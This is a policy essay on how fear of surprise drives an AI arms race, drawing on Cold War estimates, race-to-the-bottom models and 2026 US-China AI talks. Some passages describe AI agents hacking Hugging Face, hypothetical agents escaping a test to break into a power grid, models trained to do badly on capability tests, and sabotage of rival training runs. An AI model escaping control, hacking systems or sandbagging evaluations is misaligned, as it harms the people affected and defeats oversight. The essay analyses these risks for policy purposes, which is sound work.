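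DARPA gradually shifted its goal from machine intelligence to faster computing. Roland and Shiman note that Congress never demanded an explanation of what had happened to the original promise.

Roland and Shiman conclude that DARPA's Strategic Computing programme failed because its parts never connected as planned, but that it spent its money about as well as any government research programme. Research on speech recognition and understanding written language met or exceeded its targets. DARPA estimated in 1988 that the programme had helped about 220 students earn master's degrees or doctorates. A scheduling program called DART helped organise transport for the 1991 Gulf War, and its admirers say that it alone repaid all the programme's spending on AI. Roland and Shiman repeat this claim but give no figures to support it.

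By the time the Japanese project ended in 1992, it had cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). The United States had therefore spent about 2.4 times as much on its response.

Japanese engineers built what they had designed. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* lists five models of parallel computer, one with 512 processors. But the machines ran programs written as statements of logic, and by 1992 the computer industry had taken a different approach. A New York Times report from that June, reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, describes the government offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, acknowledged that the project had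 failed to reach "such grand goals".

The project's defenders pointed to its research and the engineers it had trained. Tick (1992) reports in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that most foreign researchers admired the project's vision and saw the lack of commercially competitive hardware as its main failure. Tick had enjoyed working at ICOT, so he was sympathetic to the project.

Roland and Shiman think the American lead over Japan in AI and software grew during these years. Strategic Computing deserves only part of the credit, since American companies were also investing heavily and Japan had chosen an approach that customers did not want.

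### The four cases together

| Case | What Americans believed | What the rival was doing | Response | When the truth was known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb | Germany might build one first | Small-scale reactor research after 1942 | Manhattan Project, about $2 billion | November 1944 |
| Soviet bomb | Most likely in mid-1953 | Crash programme, helped by spies | Little beforehand, then the hydrogen bomb | September 1949 |
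| Missile gap | Dozens or hundreds of ICBMs | Four at one base, with many more missiles aimed at Europe | Faster and larger missile programmes | September 1961 |
| Fifth Generation | Japan might take the lead in AI | Building logic computers with little commercial future | Strategic Computing, about $1 billion | June 1992, though DARPA's leaders said they had doubted the threat from the start |

Three of these four fears were exaggerated, but four well-known cases are not a fair sample and cannot show how often such fears are exaggerated. People remember these cases because the estimates were badly wrong or the response was enormous, and few historians write books about estimates that were roughly right. To find the real rate, a researcher would have to score every estimate an agency issued over some period.

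These cases help show how estimates of rivals go wrong. Secrecy made the errors larger, but it did not determine whether a rival was overestimated or underestimated. Americans underestimated the Soviet bomb and overestimated Soviet missiles, although the Soviet Union hid both. Japan caused alarm even though it hid very little.

Contempt for a rival leads people to underestimate it. Groves doubted that Soviet industry could do what American industry had done, much as American officials later doubted that China could produce advanced AI without the best chips. German physicists made the same mistake about the United States. In August 1945 the British, who were secretly recording Heisenberg and other captured physicists, told them about Hiroshima. Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the bomb was atomic.

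Worst-case reasoning has the opposite effect, and it is especially tempting after a bad surprise. Analysts whose colleagues had been late about the Soviet bomb did not want to be late about Soviet missiles. A cautious assumption can be sensible when a government is choosing its defences, but it causes trouble when the next office treats it as a fact and adds a margin of its own. If analysts believe that a rival has 20 missiles, and three offices in turn add 50% to be safe, the final figure is

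20 × 1.5³ = 67.5.

No office has exaggerated wildly, but the total is more than three times too high. Analysts can avoid this by reporting their best estimate separately from any safety margin.

Institutions also benefit from some errors. The Air Force gave the highest estimates of Soviet ICBMs and wanted more of its own. Gresham reports that the general in charge of its nuclear bombers and missiles pressed for 10,000 Minuteman missiles, about ten times as many as the United States eventually built. The CIA also had an interest, in protecting its reputation. Its *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a draft briefing paper, conceded that the official estimates had contributed to the crisis but denied that they had caused it. Such interests are a reason to ask for the evidence behind an estimate and to compare it with one from an office that has nothing to gain. They don't prove that the estimate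 is wrong, since the Air Force would also have wanted more missiles if the gap had been real.

In two of the cases, Americans focused too much on what a rival could build and too little on what it would choose to build. Germany and the Soviet Union each considered the weapon that Americans feared and decided that, for the time being, their money was better spent on something else. The Soviet bomb shows the reverse problem. Stalin was willing to sacrifice almost anything to get it, and spies had brought his scientists so much of the American research that they did not have to repeat all of it. Distillation can give AI developers a similar shortcut.

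## How fear of surprise can drive an AI arms race, and what could slow it

A country that fears surprise can help create the threat it is afraid of. When American officials overestimated the number of Soviet missiles, the United States built more of its own, which gave Soviet planners a real build-up to worry about.

Fear of surprise could drive an AI arms race between the United States and China because neither can see what the other is developing in secret. Officials on each side know that companies keep some models to themselves and that armed forces can adapt a public model without telling anyone. They can't rule out the worst, so they prepare for it by spending more, restricting exports or fielding systems sooner. The other side's officials can see these preparations much more easily than the fear behind them, so they take them as evidence of hostile plans and prepare in turn, which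 seems to confirm the original fear.

The exaggeration need not be large. Suppose each country wants to match the other's effort in military AI, and adds 20% to what it can see to allow for what it can't. An effort of 100 on one side leads to 120 on the other, then 144, and after four responses it has passed 200, though neither country wanted to be ahead. In general, if each country aims for a fraction r of what it believes the other has, and overestimates the other by a fraction x, each response multiplies the effort by

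r × (1 + x).

If both would settle for 80% of what they think the other has, the multiplier is 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, and their efforts slowly shrink. If both insist on being 10% ahead, their efforts grow even when each knows exactly what the other is doing. Better intelligence can therefore slow a race driven by exaggerated estimates, but not one in which both countries demand superiority, the goal the Pentagon set for DARPA in its 1995 directive.

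### The security dilemma

In 1978 Robert Jervis described the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself "decrease the security of others". He thought the dilemma was worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI models that find software flaws are very hard to classify as offensive or defensive, because a defender who wants to repair a flaw needs the same model as an attacker who wants to exploit it.

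Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, draws on the political scientist Charles Glaser to argue that making a rival less secure is not always a mistake, since it may deter an attack. It does harm when the rival's response leaves both sides no safer, or worse off. Germany became interested in poison gas during the First World War partly because it feared French work on it. Soldiers on both sides then suffered from gas, and neither side gained much.

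An agency that promises to surprise its rivals gives them a reason to worry. In July 2026, DARPA's website said its mission was to "create and prevent technological surprise". China's 2019 defence white paper had already listed technology surprise among the country's risks. DARPA's wording probably matters less than budgets and export controls, and China would worry about secret American weapons without it. A state usually has to show a capability to deter anyone with it, and showing it would end the surprise. This weakens the argument, which a supporter might make, that DARPA's promise makes rivals more cautious.

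An agency can also choose research that threatens others less. For example, the AI Cyber Challenge teams released their tools for free, so Chinese programmers could use them to repair their own software.

### A model of a race to be first

Fear of losing can also lead developers to take risks with their own technology. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has ability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

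A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows how able the other is. The leader is ahead by a gap Δ and keeps a safety level of s. The follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which makes up for its lower ability. Its AI would then work with a probability of almost s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about that much to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The follower holds back as long as

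s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ,

which simplifies to

s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the follower to overtake, so it chooses a safety level of s = Δ / e, where Δ is the gap between them and e is their enmity. If the gap is larger than the enmity, it chooses s = 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.5. The follower then gets 0.3 whether it waits (0.5 × 0.6) or overtakes (0.5 − 0.2). If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4, for a payoff higher than the 0.36 it would get by waiting. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2, and the chance of a disaster rises from 50% to 80%. The leader takes these risks only because the follower might build, although in both cases it never does.

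### When knowing more is dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a disaster more likely. In their model the teams draw their abilities at random from a range that starts at 0, and a wider range makes ability more important compared with cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Range of abilities | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
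|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that does not know where it stands cannot tell whether cutting corners would win the race or only spoil a victory it would have had anyway. A team may not know even its own ability. In 2013, for example, AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

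When teams' abilities can vary widely, a race is most dangerous if each team knows the other's ability as well as its own. A team that knows only its own ability cuts corners if it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only when both teams are weak. When each team knows both abilities, the winner is dangerous whenever the teams are close in ability, even if both are strong. Doubling the range of abilities cuts the chance that both teams are weak to about a quarter of what it was, but it only halves the chance that they are close.

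Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. In their version a team's performance k is still its ability minus its safety, but team 1 beats team 2 with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant and m measures how decisive a small lead is. If m is 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning, which is hardly worth a risk. If m is 50, the same lead gives a 99% chance.

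Emery-Xu and colleagues found that full information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads are decisive. In one example with an enmity of 0.9, this happens once m, which sets how decisive a lead is, reaches 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. Below it, the race is safer when both sides know their relative positions. They also found that the danger rises if the loser runs risky tests of its own, since each side then bears the full disadvantage of its own caution but shares the benefit with its rival.

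So it matters a great deal whether small leads in AI are decisive. Companies overtake one another every few months without any of them winning for good, which suggests that small leads are not decisive. They could become so if one company's models became able to improve themselves too quickly for anyone else to catch up. Rankings that put Chinese models about three months behind American ones would then be dangerous, because both sides would see that the race was close.

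The models differ on whether a large lead is safe. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a bigger gap always makes the race safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a later model of the same kind, a bigger gap also helps when the rivals are only moderately hostile, because the weaker side leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, in that model a bigger gap increases the risk when enmity is high. A state that is far behind and dreads losing may decide it has little to lose by gambling on the technology.

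Nobody has tested these models against a fair sample of real races. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer four historical examples, one for each combination of a large or small gap and public or private information, but these only illustrate the theory. Their account of the space race also relies on Sputnik having surprised American policymakers, but it did not surprise Eisenhower. All of these models also assume that safety work slows development. For weapons this is often wrong, because an air force gains nothing from a drone that crashes. The models are useful for working out which changes would make a race more or less dangerous, but their percentages mean little.

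### Accidents and lost control

A country can win an arms race and still be harmed by what it has built. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, former Secretary of the Navy Richard Danzig argued that superiority is not the same as security, because it may deter attacks but cannot deter accidents. New military technology also spreads quickly, often to countries that spend less on safety. Danzig expected the United States to lose control of some of what it created, and thought nobody could reliably estimate the risk.

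He had little faith in the usual safeguard of keeping a human "in the loop" to approve important decisions. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018) summarises his view that it is probably too late by the time a decision reaches that person. He told the same outlet that "error is as important as malevolence". According to CNAS, the director of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office sat on the panel at the report's launch, so the agency heard the argument early.

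Danzig drew mainly on experience with nuclear weapons, aircraft and computers. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). No government had ordered the attack, so no threat of retaliation could have prevented it.

Danzig wanted the armed forces to plan for accidents as seriously as for attacks, and to design systems that do less harm when they fail. He also wanted the United States to help its opponents keep control of their own technology, since a virus or an AI system that escapes in one country can do damage in another. This is hard to ask of an agency whose job is to stay ahead of those opponents, but some help would give little away. For example, the United States could explain how it tests an AI system without explaining how the system works.

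### Whether "arms race" is the right name

Paul Scharre, also of CNAS, thinks the term "arms race" is wrong and may do harm. AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and most of its uses have nothing to do with weapons. He also applies the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, which looks for abnormal growth in military spending of more than 10% a year after inflation, compared with a usual 4% to 5%. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI's share at roughly 1% and called the contest an "adoption competition". China's official defence budget grew by 7.2% a year from 2023 to 2025 before adjusting for inflation, which is below Wallace's threshold, but outsiders doubt that it covers all military spending.

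The test made more sense in 2021 than it does now. Private companies pay for the frontier models, and the Pentagon has ordered its staff to adopt new ones within 30 days of their release. A Chinese planner should therefore count private spending as well as the Pentagon's. Scharre is still right that most of this money is not going into weapons.

One danger Scharre sees in the competition is that war becomes too fast for people to control. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines made decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad. If each side automates a little more to keep up with the other, both lose control without gaining an advantage. Scharre compares this with automated share trading, which has caused sudden crashes. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices move too fast, but they have a regulator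 who can impose that rule on everyone, and states have no such regulator.

The other danger is that armed forces skip tests to field AI sooner. Schedule pressure led the developers of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. In April 2000 that problem caused a crash that killed 19 people. No foreign rival was about to field a similar aircraft, so the pressure came from deadlines at home. An AI race would add to such pressure, some of which would remain even without a race.

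Slow procurement offers little protection, because an organisation can move slowly through most of a project and still rush the tests. Scharre therefore recommends spending more on testing. He also asks officials to stop talking about an "AI arms race", since the phrase encourages other countries to take shortcuts.

In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that talk of a race creates the security dilemma it is meant to describe. They point out that a race has a finish line, while countries keep developing military AI indefinitely. They also think a leader often helps its rivals. OpenAI didn't explain its methods when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but competitors now knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

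### The case against restraint

Many American officials think that slowing down would be more dangerous than racing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has written that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Some people who want to slow down also fear a Chinese lead. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown on safety grounds, but wrote in the same essay that such a lead would be a grave danger to the world.

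The best evidence for this side comes from the history of biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and three years later the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme. If it had used those weapons in a war and they had worked as intended, American restraint would have led to a disastrous surprise.

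But the same case shows why restraint failed to reassure anyone. Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet programme, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their sites in 1991. The secret programme also harmed the Soviet Union itself when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Restraint that a rival could check might have worked better, though a government determined to cheat might have refused inspections.

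A country can also be cautious about using a technology without giving up research on it, as Britain was with radar chaff. For AI, this might mean testing how well models can control weapons while keeping the models away from real weapons. This approach would not satisfy people who fear the research itself, such as those who think a sufficiently capable model could escape during a test.

Hegseth and his critics disagree mainly about how long a lead would last. If the first country to reach a certain level of AI could stay ahead for good, even a small chance of losing the race would justify large risks. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because AI methods spread quickly and shortages of chips and electricity would slow even a model that could improve itself. The evidence so far supports their view, but it comes from models that still needed people to improve them, so it doesn't show how long a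 lead would last if models could improve themselves.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence. They argued that no great power would let a rival build AI powerful enough to dominate it, and that each could probably stop the attempt. It might spy on the project, secretly corrupt the model's training, attack the data centre's power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. If every government expects this, none has much reason to try to build such AI. The paper called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

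They were arguing partly against a congressional advisory commission's 2024 recommendation for an American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. They argued that China would notice such a project and might attack it. To make deterrence more stable, they suggested that governments explain in advance what they would respond to and how, and build large data centres far from cities.

AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied with the essay *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*. The policy scholar Jason Ross Arnold argued that deterrence through mutual sabotage has an "observability problem", because a government can deter only what it can detect. Satellites can detect a missile launch but not a new training method, and a data centre looks the same from above whether it is training a dangerous model or a harmless one.

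False alarms would be a serious problem, as they are whenever real threats are rare. If only one large model in 50 were dangerous, even spies who were right about 90% of the time could easily flag more harmless projects than dangerous ones, and each mistaken act of sabotage could start a war. Nuclear deterrence is safer in this respect, because a government can wait until an attack has happened before it retaliates, whereas it has to sabotage a project before any harm is done.

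Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, answered that deterrence was still the best option. They have a point that governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes a doctrine for it, so it makes sense to discuss limits beforehand. Governments may also have less reason to strike than the proposal assumes. Arbel and Tokson note that many Chinese nuclear weapons do not depend on networks that an AI could hack. A country with such weapons would still have their protection if it fell behind in AI.

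### Talks between the United States and China

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi discussed an official dialogue on AI, and in Washington that September they agreed to it. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after the administration's new name for AI, and also announced a channel for reporting serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

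Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed not to let AI act by itself in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Their next meeting is due at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Neither country could check whether the other was keeping this promise. Satellites can't detect whether a general approved an action, and Bessent did not say what counts as a major one. Even an honest government could follow the promise's wording but fail to serve its purpose. American forces used Maven to rank about 1,000 targets in a day, and an officer who has seconds to consider each target is involved but has little control. The promise may still help inside each country by giving officers and engineers a reason to object to a system that leaves people out.

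But three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Analysts thought this could strain the two countries' truce, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the summit Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Xi's position is partly self-interested, since China is behind and would benefit if the United States slowed down. Beijing has objected to measures that would make it harder for China to catch up.

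Talks can be worthwhile even if they produce no agreement. Former American officials told Chow (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026) that talks give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn the same about the United States, so both delegations have a reason to say as little as possible.

### Incident alerts

The reporting channel resembles something Danzig recommended in 2018, and it requires less trust than most agreements. Suppose an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether this was an attack. An American warning could include the agents' network addresses and instructions for stopping them, which Chinese engineers could try at once. The warning would not prove the break-in was an accident, but an attacker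 would be unlikely to share that information.

The recipient can check an alert this way, but when no alert comes, it cannot check whether an accident has happened. A government may prefer to hide an accident that would reveal a secret model. It may also not know about the accident, because the company involved will usually find out first, and Lim and Kok note that companies have no part in the scheme. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

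Earlier hotlines have a poor record. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Regular drills would help, since each side would learn before a crisis whether the other answers.

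### Outside testing and the Paris Call

Each country can already test the other's public models, but American testers have better access. China's best models are open-weight, so American testers can run them on their own computers and examine them in detail. The best American models are closed, so Chinese testers get only the access the companies allow. Neither country can test the other's secret models, which are the ones it fears most.

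Governments could let neutral experts test secret models and publish only whether the models passed. But the tested country might worry about leaks, and its rival might suspect that the experts had seen a weakened version. Showing that a testing system exists is easier than proving what the tests found. Scharre suggests that states invest visibly in test centres and safety research, because a rival is more likely to believe a signal that costs money. The rival still could not tell whether commanders act on the results.

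On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed. With terms this loose, it would be hard to accuse any signatory of breaking its promise. The companies could make the promise more useful by announcing which models they had given to which testers, and when, because the testers could then confirm or deny those claims.

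### Limits on what AI can do

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

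perplexity = e^(average loss per token).

The loss for each token is −ln p, as in distillation. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and a better model that always gives it 50% has a lower perplexity of 2.

Perplexity has some advantages for verification. Inspectors with access to a model could measure it with little computing power on text that the developer had never seen, without having to agree on which skills are dangerous. They would have to adjust for differences in how models divide text into tokens, but this is not difficult.

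Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work with others on the idea. He also objected strongly that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily manipulate it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Such training could make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Tests of dangerous skills would be harder to evade in this way, but a developer could still train a model to do badly on them.

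Even a good measure would apply only to models that inspectors could find. The superpowers faced a similar problem with long-range missiles in 1972, and they agreed to limit launchers because satellites could count those. The nearest equivalent for AI may be large groups of advanced chips, which need buildings and power supplies that are hard to hide. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training, so inspectors could later check whether a developer had described its work truthfully.

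China and the United States would both have to admit inspectors to commercial data centres, and China would have to accept a limit on chips while it had fewer good ones than the United States. China might agree if the limit were well above what it already had, but such a limit would do little to slow the United States in the meantime. Even if inspectors counted every chip correctly, they could miss a better training method, such as the one that let DeepSeek surprise American officials in 2025.
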